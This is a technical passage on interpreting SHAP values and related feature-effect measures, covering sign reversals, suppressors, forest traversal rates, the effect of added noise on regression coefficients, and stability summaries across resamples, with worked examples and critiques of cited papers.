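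A reversed direction also appears in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025), which examines a neural network that classifies jets, narrow sprays of particles, by whether a quark or a gluon produced them. Quark jets are typically narrow, but narrow jets got SHAP values that pointed towards a gluon. The paper attributes this to a limitation of SHAP, noting that width is correlated with the number of particles, and that low widths occur both in quark jets with few particles and in some gluon jets with many. But the sign could equally describe the network correctly. If a narrow jet with many particles is more likely to come from a gluon, a good classifier that accounts for the number of particles should use width in this way.

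Gerstorfer and colleagues cite Janzing and colleagues on which version of SHAP values to choose but do not say which one they used. Their positive trends for fish height and number of rooms could therefore come from the forest, from conditional SHAP values, or from both.

### Suppressors

A suppressor has no association with the target, so an analyst who wants a trend in the data would want its trend to be zero. Wilming and colleagues calculated several versions of the Shapley value for a suppressor. Their target is either −1 or 1. The first feature is the target plus noise. The second, the suppressor, is only noise, and its correlation with the first feature's noise is c. The best classifier gives the suppressor a weight opposite in sign to c.

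The interventional SHAP value of the suppressor is its weight times its value, so its trend is −1 when c is positive and 1 when c is negative. The conditional SHAP value is half of this product, plus a term that depends on the first feature. Neither SHAP value is zero unless the two noises are uncorrelated.

In the earlier example, x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η and the model predicts x₁ − x₂. Suppose the signal z and the disturbance η are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Knowing x₂ alone does not change the expected prediction. If x₁ is already known, the expected prediction is x₁/2, so learning x₂ changes it by x₁/2 − x₂. The conditional Shapley value φ₂ is half of this change, x₁/4 − x₂/2. Its correlation with x₂ is −0.71, so using conditional values weakens the suppressor's trend from −1 but does not remove it.

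Wilming and colleagues also consider Shapley values that divide up R², the share of the target's variance that a model explains. This method gives one value per feature for a whole dataset, so it measures importance, not trend. If the analyst refits the model for every set of features, the suppressor, x₂, still gets credit. In the example, x₁ alone explains half the variance and the two features together explain all of it, so x₁ gets 0.75 and x₂ gets 0.25. Of the Shapley variants that Wilming and colleagues examined, the only one that gives the suppressor exactly zero keeps the full model and credits each feature with its weight times its correlation with the target.

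Martin and Haufe find the same problem in their diabetes example, where the Shapley values of carbohydrate intake fall as intake rises. They propose a modified Shapley value that accounts for the causal structure.

### Important features with no trend

A correlation can also be zero when a feature matters a great deal. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove this for SHAP importance and a linear measure of direction, using the model

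f(x₁, x₂) = a(x₁² − E[x₁²]) + cx₂,

in which the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and x₁ is distributed symmetrically around zero. Because the model simply adds two separate effects, each feature's SHAP value is its own term. If both features are normally distributed and a = c = 1, the first has a SHAP importance of 0.97 and the second 0.80. But x₁² is equally large for high and low values of x₁, so the correlation between x₁ and its SHAP values is zero. The second feature is less important and has a trend of 1.

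Zero is a reasonable value for r_S here because the prediction rises as often as it falls, but it doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant. The value also depends on which cases the analyst explains. With the same model and baseline, r_S is 0.94 for only the cases with positive x₁ and −0.94 for only those with negative x₁. Gerstorfer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and warn that SHAP plots can show different trends for the features if the selected data are unrepresentative.

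Kim and colleagues propose reporting direction separately from importance. They pick the features with the highest SHAP importance, fit a linear regression to the model's predictions using only those features, and report each coefficient with a confidence interval. They tested this on simulated data that included two features with linear effects, one with a symmetric effect, a pair that mattered only through their interaction, and several others. In all 100 repetitions, the coefficients for the two features with linear effects had the correct sign. On average, 56% of the selected features had no clear direction.

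The same thing happened in some real data. For random forests trained on a bicycle-sharing dataset, 36% of the selected features had intervals that included zero, while none did for a dataset on power-plant output. However, these coefficients are partial associations with the model's predictions, so correlation between features can reverse the signs of the coefficients, as in any other regression.

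### Traversal rates

The two new measures that Gerstorfer and colleagues propose use the splits in a random forest and no SHAP values. Suppose the forest splits on feature F in n places. Each split sends the cases with lower values of F to a group L and those with higher values to a group R. The absolute traversal rate gives the split a score of 1 if the average target is higher in R, −1 if it is higher in L and 0 if the averages are equal. It is the mean of these scores,

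ATR = (1/n) × [number of splits with avg(R) > avg(L) − number with avg(R) < avg(L)].

Gerstorfer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small tree that has three splits on the same feature:

| Split | Targets in L | Targets in R | Averages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (root) | 2, 4, 7, 3 | 8, 12, 4, 6 | 4 and 7.5 | 1 |
| Second | 7 | 3 | 7 and 3 | −1 |
| Third | 8, 12 | 4, 6 | 10 and 5 | −1 |

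The paper does not give the rate for this tree, but it is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3. The root split divides all eight cases, and the target is higher on the side with higher feature values. The rate is still negative because every split counts equally, and the other two splits, which divide only two and four cases, show the opposite trend. Weighting the splits by the number of cases would give (8 − 2 − 4)/14 = 0.14, which is positive.

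The relative traversal rate takes the size of the differences into account. With L and R standing for the average targets in the two groups, Gerstorfer and colleagues define it as

RTR = 2 × Σ (R − L) / |L + R|.

For the tree above, the three terms are 0.30, −0.40 and −0.33, which gives an RTR of −0.86. The formula as printed sums over the splits without dividing by their number, so the RTR would grow in magnitude with the size of the forest. Dividing by three gives −0.29. The denominator can also be close to zero. If the target is standardised, one group may have an average of 0.5 and the other −0.49, and dividing by their sum, 0.01, would make this one split dominate the total.

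Gerstorfer and colleagues point out that traversal rates depend only on the forest, so, unlike a Shapley-based trend, they can't change with the choice of cases to explain. They also say that one can compute the rates without knowing any of the other features. The arithmetic doesn't require the other features, but they still affect the result. The root split compares cases that may differ in every other way, so it reflects marginal association. A lower split compares cases that earlier splits have already sorted, often by other features, so it is closer to partial association. The absolute rate combines the two in proportions that depend on how deep the trees are and where the feature appears in them.

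### An application to reward models

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports both the correlation and the slope, so readers can see what each one adds. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person has chosen the better one. To find out which pairs such models memorise, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the data, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of five. For each pair, they then compared how much probability the two groups of models gave to the person's choice.

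Next, they trained a small neural network to predict these probabilities from features of each pair, such as the difference in length between the responses. The SHAP values explain this second network. On PRISM, one of the two datasets, the network accounted for 56% of the variance for pairs the reward models had seen and 52% for pairs they had not. The table shows two of the features. The user margin is the difference between the person's scores for the two responses. The moderation flag records whether only one response violated a safety policy.

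| Feature | Pairs | SHAP importance | r_S | Shapley slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User margin | Seen in training | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| User margin | Unseen | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Moderation flag | Seen in training | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Moderation flag | Unseen | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 |

The correlations for the user margin are almost the same for seen and unseen pairs, but the slope is three times as large for pairs the models had seen. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models memorise pairs in which the person had a strong preference, which ought to be the easy ones. An analyst who looked only at r_S would have missed this. The moderation flag has the highest correlation in the table, but its importance rounds to zero. It differs between the two responses in only 0.57% of pairs, so it hardly affects the average, but its slope shows that it matters when it does differ.

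Verhoeven and colleagues' printed formula for the slope does not match their description. They describe the Shapley slope, which is the expected increase in the SHAP value when the feature rises by one unit. But the printed formula is r(φ, ŷ) × σ(ŷ)/σ(φ), where φ is the SHAP value and ŷ is the network's prediction. This is the slope of a line that predicts ŷ from φ, and the feature's own values don't appear in it. In a linear model with independent features, it equals 1 for every feature with a non-zero coefficient, even if the coefficient is negative.

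The published figures fit the description rather than the formula. Many are negative, and their signs match those of the correlations. Their sizes also fit the description. If the user margin is standardised and roughly normal, its average distance from the mean is about 0.8, so slopes of 0.45 and 0.14 imply importances of about 0.36 and 0.11, close to the reported 0.35 and 0.11.

It is less clear which version of SHAP they used. They call their values conditional, but they set aside 1,000 pairs "for perturbation", which suggests they filled in absent features from those pairs independently of the known ones. That would make the values interventional, and correlated features could then have opposite signs for the reasons given above. In the second dataset, COMMUNITY, the correlations for unseen pairs are 0.43 for the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), −0.24 for the number of distinct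 words and −0.30 for the number of sentences. Longer responses usually have more of all three, so interpreting any of these signs separately would be risky.

Verhoeven and colleagues also add up the SHAP values of related features, such as all the measures of length and complexity, and *An Interpretable Linguistically-Grounded Analysis of Scene Saliency in Movie Screenplays* does the same for its groups of features. Adding them up removes the disagreement between the versions in the two-feature example, because φ₁ + φ₂ equals the prediction minus its average in both. But a group of features has no single value to correlate with the summed SHAP values, so the analyst loses the separate trends.

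## What mixing noise into the data does to a measured effect

Gerstorfer and colleagues tested robustness by adding noise to their data. A measure may be robust to noise added in one place but not in another. The table lists four of the places where an analyst can add noise.

| Where the noise goes | The model | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Features, before training | Retrained | Would less accurate measurements of the features lead to the same conclusion? |
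| Target, before training | Retrained | Would a less accurate record of the outcome lead to the same conclusion? |
| Extra columns of pure noise | Retrained | Do irrelevant features get credit, or disturb the results for relevant ones? |
| Data used to compute the explanation | Fixed | Does the explanation of one model depend on the data used to compute it? |

Noise in the target doesn't bias the coefficients of a linear regression, because the model already includes an error term for the target, but it makes them vary more between samples. In the earlier example with a true coefficient of 0.1, 100 cases and a correlation of 0.8 between the features, about 12% of samples gave a negative estimate. Adding noise with a variance of 1 to the target raises this to about 30%.

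Extra columns of pure noise don't bias the other coefficients either, as long as there are more cases than columns. With more columns than cases, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, and a common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) found that, with that choice, adding many noise columns of a suitable variance makes the model perform like ridge regression with the best possible penalty on the informative features alone.

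In one test, *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) kept the model fixed and added noise only to the inputs used to train a separate explainer, the program that produces the explanations. On a dataset of mushrooms, the explanations hardly changed. This is evidence that the explainer is stable, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on noisy data would have the same explanation.

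Gerstorfer and colleagues add noise to the features before training. Their software trains a forest and a linear model on its input data, so the noise changes both the models and the data used to calculate the trends. Seven of the ten features in their synthetic data are uninformative, so that experiment also tests the effect of irrelevant features.

### How much signal the mixture keeps

Gerstorfer and colleagues standardised a dataset B of 1,000 cases and a noise dataset N of the same shape, and combined them as

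D = (1 − w)B + wN,

with the noise share w running from 0.01 to 1. They do not work out what this does to a coefficient. The algebra in the rest of this section is therefore a derivation and not a published result, except where it names a source. It assumes that the noise in each column is independent of everything else, and that the sample is large enough for chance correlations to be negligible. The noise can be normal or uniform, since the regression results depend only on its variance.

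The noise share is a weight and not a share of the variance. Because the signal and the noise are independent, their variances add up to (1 − w)² + w², and the signal's share of the total is

s = (1 − w)² / ((1 − w)² + w²).

The signal makes up 98.8% of the variance at w = 0.1, 90% at w = 0.25, 10% at w = 0.75, and only 1.2% at w = 0.9. Equal steps along the noise axis of a graph therefore reduce data quality by very different amounts. A measure that keeps its sign up to w = 0.3 does so while noise makes up no more than about 16% of the variance.

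### One feature: attenuation

Suppose that a target has a slope of β on a single standardised feature, and that we mix noise into the feature but not the target. The covariance between the two falls from β to (1 − w)β. Dividing by the feature's new variance gives the new coefficient,

β(1 − w) / ((1 − w)² + w²).

As the noise share w increases, the coefficient first rises to 1.21β at about w = 0.29, then returns to β at w = 0.5 and falls towards zero. It rises because multiplying the feature by 1 − w shrinks its scale, which makes the coefficient larger, and at low noise shares this outweighs the effect of the noise. The association itself does not become stronger. If the analyst rescales the mixed feature to a variance of 1, the coefficient is √s × β, which only falls as w increases.

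| w | Signal's share of variance | Coefficient, not rescaled | Coefficient, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.8% | 1.10β | 0.99β |
| 0.29 | 86% | 1.21β | 0.93β |
| 0.50 | 50% | 1.00β | 0.71β |
| 0.75 | 10% | 0.40β | 0.32β |
| 0.90 | 1.2% | 0.12β | 0.11β |

Statisticians have long studied this problem as measurement error, or errors in variables. If we divide the mixture by 1 − w, it becomes the original feature plus noise with variance

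λ = (w / (1 − w))².

Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, give the standard result that such noise multiplies the slope by what they call the attenuation factor, the feature's variance divided by the total variance. Here that factor is 1/(1 + λ), which equals s. They also show that rescaling the noisy feature to a variance of 1 gives the milder factor 1/√(1 + λ), as in the last column of the table.

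Gerstorfer and colleagues don't state whether they rescaled the mixture or also mixed noise into the target. If they mixed separate noise into the target with the same w, the coefficient would be sβ with or without rescaling. Without these details, the size of a coefficient on a noise graph is hard to interpret, though none of the choices affects its sign. The Shapley-based trend r_S avoids the problem of interpreting size only because it doesn't measure size.

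Noise also weakens curved effects more than linear ones. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* notes that measurement error makes a curved relation look more linear. If the data are normally distributed and the feature is rescaled, noise multiplies the linear part of an effect by √s and the quadratic part by s. At w = 0.75, about 32% of the linear part and 10% of the quadratic part remain.

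### Several features: noise acts like a ridge penalty

With several features, noise can change signs. Independent noise adds to the variance of each feature but not to the covariances between them. In the two-feature case, if we divide the mixture by 1 − w, the equations for the coefficients become

r₁y = (1 + λ)β₁ + r₁₂β₂

r₂y = r₁₂β₁ + (1 + λ)β₂

and the solution for the first feature is

β₁ = ((1 + λ)r₁y − r₁₂r₂y) / ((1 + λ)² − r₁₂²).

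These are the equations of ridge regression with penalty λ = (w/(1 − w))². For any number of features, the coefficients are (R + λI)⁻¹c, where R is the matrix of correlations between the features, I is the identity matrix and c lists the features' correlations with the target. For the original mixture, all the coefficients are larger by a factor of 1/(1 − w). Rescaling the features or mixing the target also multiplies all the coefficients by one positive number, so their signs match those of ridge regression in every version of the experiment.

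Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*, show that a linear model's squared error on noisy features, averaged over the noise, equals its squared error on clean features plus a penalty that grows with the squares of the coefficients. A model with large coefficients of opposite sign is vulnerable because it relies on small differences between features, which noise swamps.

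Bishop (1995) treated this equivalence for neural networks in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*; Tikhonov regularisation is another name for a ridge-type penalty. In *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) average over many noisy copies of the data and show that the equivalence is exact for linear regression but only approximate for logistic regression, where the penalty also depends on how confident the predictions are. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) likewise obtains a weighted ridge penalty as the number of noise samples goes to infinity. With a single noisy dataset, as in each of Gerstorfer and colleagues' trials, the equivalence is only approximate and improves with the number of cases.

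In the earlier example with correlations of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, the first coefficient crosses zero at a ridge penalty of 0.2, which corresponds to about w = 0.31. The next table gives the coefficients when the analyst mixes noise into the features and rescales them but leaves the target unchanged.

| w | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | −0.29 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | −0.17 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.01 | 0.84 |
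| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The first coefficient changes sign even in an infinitely large sample, so the change is systematic rather than a result of unstable estimates. As noise increases, the coefficients reflect each feature's partial association with the target less and its marginal association more. At high noise shares, the ratio of the two coefficients is close to 0.6 to 0.9, the ratio of the features' separate correlations with the target.

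The sign change comes from the noise in the second feature. If only the first feature were noisy, its coefficient would shrink but stay negative. Jerzak and Jessee give the shrinkage factor, which is calculated using only the part of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain. Here that part is 0.36, so noise with a variance of 1 multiplies the first coefficient by 0.36/1.36 = 0.26. If only the second feature were noisy, the first coefficient would still cross zero at λ = 0.2, because controlling for a noisy measurement of the second feature doesn't fully control for the feature itself. In *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024) compare the extreme case, controlling for a variable that is almost all measurement error, to controlling for the output of a random number generator.

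When features are correlated, noise doesn't necessarily shrink every coefficient, although Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague call the coefficients from noisy data "attenuated (biased toward zero)". Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Random measurement error*, using records of 7,395 patients with vascular disease. They estimated the effect of systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two standard readings, on the risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death, and added random errors 1,000 times at each noise level. Noise in systolic pressure weakened its estimated effect. Noise in a second variable weakened that effect when the variable was diastolic pressure, the lower reading, but strengthened it when the variable was the ratio of ankle to arm blood pressure.

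The two-feature formula explains the difference, although Brakenhoff and colleagues used a survival model rather than a linear one. Noise in the second feature reduces the influence of r₁₂r₂y, the term the formula subtracts. The ankle ratio was negatively associated with both systolic pressure and risk, so this product was positive and weakening the adjustment raised the estimate. Diastolic pressure was positively correlated with systolic pressure but slightly negatively associated with risk, so the product was negative and weakening the adjustment lowered the estimate.

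In the fish data, height has a negative coefficient but a positive correlation with length. By the same algebra, every coefficient eventually takes the sign of its feature's correlation with the target as λ grows, so the average coefficient of height must become positive at some noise share below 1. With p features, a coefficient can cross zero up to p − 1 times on the way. A pure suppressor is an exception because it has no correlation with the target. In the earlier example, its coefficient shrinks from −1 to −0.20 at w = 0.5 and approaches zero without becoming positive.

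Using a more flexible model wouldn't remove the sign change. If the features, target and noise are all normally distributed, the best possible prediction from the noisy features is linear, with the coefficients given above. If a forest learned this prediction perfectly, the first feature's interventional r_S would be −1 below w = 0.31 and 1 above it. A trend that stays positive at every noise share may mean that the model didn't learn the negative partial association.

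Near w = 1, sampling error also makes signs vary. With 1,000 cases, the first coefficient in the table is about two standard errors above zero at w = 0.9, so about 2% of trials would give a negative estimate, rising to about 16% at w = 0.95.

Correcting for the noise is one way to distinguish the systematic change from sampling error. In a noise experiment, the analyst knows the variance of the noise and can subtract it from the variances of the noisy features before solving for the coefficients. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague describe this correction, and *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) relates it to total least squares, whose inventors described it as a kind of reverse ridge regression. In large samples, the correction would restore the first feature's negative coefficient at any w below 1, but it would not remove the sampling error.

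### Noise only in the data used for the explanation

Adding noise to the data can change a fixed model's explanation but not its coefficients. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) reports an example with small input changes chosen to worsen the model's predictions. The model's ability to rank cases sometimes fell by only a few percentage points, while its SHAP values shifted substantially.

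Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, derived limits on the size of such changes for two kinds of graph. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction when one feature is set to a chosen value in every case and the other features are left as they are. Interventional SHAP values use this same average when only one feature is known. An accumulated local effects plot divides the feature's range into narrow bins and uses the cases in each bin to calculate the average change in the prediction when the feature moves from the bin's lower edge to its upper edge. It then adds up these changes from left to right.

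For partial dependence, the limit is

|PD(x) − PD′(x)| ≤ 2B × d,

where B is the largest absolute prediction the model can make. The distance d measures how much the distribution of the other features has changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. If a model predicts probabilities and d is 0.1, no point on the graph can move by more than 0.2. This is looser than necessary, because subtracting 0.5 from every prediction leaves the changes the same but reduces B from 1 to 0.5, which halves the limit.

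For accumulated local effects, the limit is

|ALE(x) − ALE′(x)| ≤ 2L × (x − x_min) × d*,

where L is the steepest slope of the model, x_min is the lower end of the feature's range, and d* is the largest change in the distribution of the other features at any fixed value of this one. The limit grows from left to right because the method adds up changes. It doesn't apply to a random forest, whose predictions jump at each split and so have no steepest slope. The limit for partial dependence does apply, since a forest's predictions are bounded.

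These limits apply to the height of a curve, but its direction can still reverse. Baniecki and colleagues describe a model that predicts 1 if two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If the second feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 3, the partial dependence of the first is 0.25 for negative values and 0.75 for positive ones, so the trend is upward. If the second feature is instead uniformly distributed between −3 and 1, the trend is downward, even though the model is the same.

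They also tested neural networks on three datasets: credit repayment, diabetes and simulated data. They left the feature being explained unchanged and altered only two others, either by adding normal noise with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.25 or by using a search algorithm to find the most damaging changes. The search could drastically change the explanation in most cases on the diabetes data, but it often had little effect on the simulated data. Partial dependence was more robust on average than conditional dependence, which averages only over cases with similar values of the feature. These experiments did not include accumulated local effects.

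In a separate experiment on six datasets, Baniecki and colleagues added noise to the networks' weights. The graph of accumulated local effects changed much less than the other two graphs, even when accuracy had clearly fallen. The researchers count this as a failure because an explanation should change when the model does.

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) later studied the same graphs without adding noise to the features. Their paper, *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, separates error due to fitting the model from error due to computing the explanation on a limited sample. For one feature in a deliberately overfitted model trained on 1,250 cases, only about 3% of the variance in partial dependence came from the explanation sample. Accumulated local effects were more sensitive to sample size. The paper leaves differences in distribution between the training data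 and the explanation data to future research.

Such noise affects interventional and conditional SHAP values differently. With a fixed linear model, the interventional r_S stays at 1 or −1 however noisy the explanation data are. Conditional SHAP values depend on the correlation between the features, which noise reduces to s × r₁₂. In the two-feature example, the first feature's conditional trend is positive when the data are clean. If the data are normally distributed and the model stays fixed, the trend becomes negative once the correlation between the features falls below 0.5, at about w = 0.44. Adding noise before training changes the same feature's coefficient from negative to positive.

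## How the stability of an explanation is measured

Two analysts can apply the same method to the same data and get different explanations. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model three times to distinguish two kinds of leukaemia in 72 patients from their gene activity, splitting the patients differently into training and test groups each time. All three models classified every test patient correctly, but the three genes with the highest SHAP importance changed from run to run. A laboratory that used one run to choose genes for costly follow-up tests would be choosing partly at random.

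### What changes between runs

An explanation can change with the training data, the seed (the number that controls the training algorithm's random choices), the noise an experimenter adds, or the cases used to compute the SHAP values. A measure of stability covers only the sources of variation that the experiment included.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, tried to separate two sources of instability, the data split and the random seed. They trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. Boosted trees are decision trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers called a pair unstable if the models reversed its order of importance more than 10% of the time. There were 162 unstable pairs when each model had its own split into training and test data, and 102 when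 only the seed changed.

They attribute about 63% of the instability to random choices in training and the rest to the choice of test cases. But a new split changes the training data as well as the test cases, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

The experiments in the next table vary different things, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | What changes between runs | What stays the same |
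|---|---|---|
| Gerstorfer and colleagues, synthetic data | Added noise | Original data |
| Gerstorfer and colleagues, housing | 70% subset of the data, and seed | Dataset that the subsets come from |
| Caraker and colleagues, fixed test set | Seed | Training data and cases explained |
| Kim and colleagues, coefficient stability | Cases explained | Trained model |
| Xiang and colleagues, gene data | Training data and cases explained | Seed |

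The SHAP calculation can itself add randomness. With 15 features there are 32,768 possible sets of known features, so Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, evaluates only some of them and picks many of these at random. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) ran it 20 times on the same case and model, asking for the four most relevant features each time. They measured agreement with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of features on every list divided by the number on at least one, and reported 0.74. Lists of four features can't give that value under this definition, because the highest possible result below 1 is 3/5, so the figure may be an average over pairs of runs.

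As a remedy, Kelodjou and colleagues evaluate complete groups of sets. With 15 features, 30 sets contain either one feature or all but one, and another 210 contain either two or all but two. An analyst who evaluates exactly these 240 sets will get the same answer every time. That answer is still an approximation, so repeating it doesn't show that it is accurate.

Kelodjou and colleagues also distinguish stability from robustness. A method is stable if repeated runs on the same input give the same explanation, and robust if similar inputs give similar explanations. Least-squares regression is stable because it always gives the same coefficients for the same data, but it isn't robust when features are nearly duplicates. Gerstorfer and colleagues' noise experiments test robustness. Resampling also changes the input, but researchers usually refer to consistency across resamples as stability,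 and the rest of this section does the same.

### The bootstrap and subsampling

Analysts rarely have a second dataset on which to check an explanation. The bootstrap imitates one by drawing new datasets from the original:

1. Draw n cases at random from the n in the dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some cases will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Train the model again on this resample.
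3. Compute the measure of interest, such as a coefficient or a Shapley-based trend. Xiang and colleagues use only the cases that the resample left out.
4. Repeat these steps many times and summarise how much the results vary.

Each bootstrap resample includes about 63% of the original cases, as *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (2022) notes. The same paper explains that the bootstrap can fail for quantities that don't change smoothly with the data. Ranks and signs are examples, because they change in jumps.

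Subsampling instead draws m cases without replacement, where m is smaller than n. This avoids duplicates, which cause trouble if the analyst then splits the resample to test the model. Copies of the same case can land in both parts, so the model is tested on a case it has already seen (*Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference*, 2025).

Subsamples overlap, so they differ from each other less than independent samples would. For an average, the standard deviation across subsamples is

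√((n − m)/m) × the standard error,

where the standard error is the standard deviation we would see across new, independent datasets of size n. The factor is 1 for subsamples of half the data, 0.65 for 70% and 0.33 for 90%. Two random 70% subsets have, on average, 70% of their cases in common. To estimate the standard error, we have to multiply the observed spread by √(m/(n − m)), which is 1.53 at 70%. The paper on cheap subsampling includes this factor in its confidence intervals. The same relation holds approximately for regression coefficients in large samples.

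Gerstorfer and colleagues report standard deviations across 70% resamples of the fish and housing data but don't say whether they drew the resamples with replacement, which affects how to read the results. Without replacement, the standard deviations would be about 0.65 times the usual standard error. With replacement, they would be about 1.2 times the standard error, because each resample is smaller than the original dataset.

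Suppose a coefficient averages 0.10 across random subsets that each contain 70% of the data, drawn without replacement, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the estimates are normally distributed, about 95% of the subsets give a positive coefficient. But the standard error of the full-data estimate is 0.092, so if the true coefficient is 0.10, only about 86% of new datasets of the same size would give a positive coefficient.

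In the housing experiment, the seed changed along with the subset. Variation due to the seed doesn't shrink when subsets overlap, so multiplying the whole spread by 1.53 would overcorrect. An analyst could measure the seed's contribution by training several forests on the same subset with different seeds.

### The mean of many runs and the result of one

For their synthetic data, Gerstorfer and colleagues plot the mean of each measure over 250 trials with a 95% confidence interval. If s is the standard deviation across trials, this interval extends 1.96 × s/√250, or about 0.12s, on either side of the mean. If the results are normally distributed, the range that contains 95% of individual results extends about 1.96s on either side, which makes it about 16 times as wide.

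For example, if a trend has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across 250 trials, the confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.16 to 0.24, so the average is clearly positive. Individual results mostly fall between −0.39 and 0.79, and about a quarter are negative. The interval doesn't show how likely an analyst with only one noisy dataset is to get the wrong sign. Running more trials would narrow the interval without making any single result more reliable. All 250 trials also start from the same 1,000 cases, so even the wider range omits the variation between original datasets.

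Overlapping subsamples create a related problem. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for feature importance, compares intervals for permutation importance, the increase in a model's error when the analyst shuffles one feature's values. Intervals that treat the subsamples as independent are very narrow. A correction that Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003 makes them much wider. It replaces the usual variance of the mean, s²/J for J subsamples, with

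s² × (1/J + n_test/n_train).

With 70% of the data used for training and the package's recommended 15 or so subsamples, the corrected interval is 2.7 times as wide as the uncorrected one. With 100 subsamples, it is 6.6 times as wide, because the correction's second term does not shrink as subsamples are added. The correction is for measures computed on held-out cases, and *xplainfi* describes its use for measures other than permutation importance as experimental.

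### Summaries of stability

Once an analyst has results from many runs, there are several ways to summarise them.

| Summary | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Spread of one feature's measure across runs | Whether the sign changes |
| Sign agreement | Share of runs that give the more common sign | How much the size varies |
| Flip rate | Share of runs that put two features in the less common order of importance | How far apart the features are |
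| Rank correlation | Spearman's ρ between the full rankings from two runs, averaged over pairs of runs | Whether the changes are near the top or the bottom |
| Top-k overlap | Features on both top-k lists divided by features on either, averaged over pairs of runs | Order within the lists |
| Relative deviation | Length of the change in the list of coefficients, divided by the length of the original list | Which coefficient changed |

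Some authors instead calculate the flip rate as the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If one run in ten reverses the order, the first definition gives 10% and the second 18%. Both have a maximum of 50%.

If the results are normally distributed, a mean and a standard deviation are enough to calculate sign agreement and the flip rate. Sign agreement is Φ(|mean|/SD), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Caraker and colleagues use the corresponding formula for the flip rate,

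flip rate = Φ(−gap/noise),

where the gap is the average difference in importance between the two features and the noise is the standard deviation of that difference. When the gap is equal to the noise, the order reverses in 16% of runs.

They checked the formula on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. When the gap was between 0.5 and 1 times the noise, the formula predicted a flip rate of 22.7%, and the observed rate was 22.9%. For smaller gaps, it predicted 40%, but the observed rate was 18%. They warn that the formula can fail when a feature's importance has two typical values, as with the lasso, a form of regression that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Their theorem limits the error, but the limit is never below 0.47 and a flip rate can't exceed 0.5, so the support for the formula comes from the empirical check.

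Two summaries can disagree about the same results. Suppose a model has coefficients of 1.00 and 0.02 for two standardised features, and five resamples give these values:

| Resample | Feature A | Feature B | Relative deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.97 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Feature B has a negative sign in two resamples out of five, so an analyst learns almost nothing about its direction, even though the average relative deviation of only 5% makes the list of coefficients look very stable. Conversely, if a resample doubled both coefficients, the relative deviation would be 100%, but every sign and rank would stay the same.

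The same kind of disagreement between measures occurs in real data. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, predicted whether medical shipments would travel by air or by land and sea. They trained each type of model on 20 random splits of the data and compared the SHAP importance rankings for all 190 pairs of splits. Logistic regression was the most stable by rank correlation over all 47 features, at 0.917, while a random forest and boosted trees averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. However, the boosted trees and the forest were the most stable by overlap of the top five features, at 0.80 and 0.76.

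The two tree-based models gave many features an importance close to zero, because most of the 47 features were yes-or-no indicators for the 38 destination countries. The order of these low-importance features changed almost freely between runs. This lowers the rank correlation, but an analyst who reads only the top of the list wouldn't notice it. Rank correlation can also make different types of model look more alike than they are. It ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 between types, mostly because they all gave most features little importance. The average overlap of their top five features was only 0.44.

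### Coefficients fitted to a forest's predictions

Kim and colleagues use relative deviation to test the coefficients in their φ-table, which come from a linear regression fitted to a model's predictions. Their stability score is the average of 1/(1 + D) over the resamples, where D is the relative deviation in one resample. The score is 1 if the coefficients never change and 0.5 if the coefficient vector always changes by as much as its original length. It is 0.95 in the small example above.

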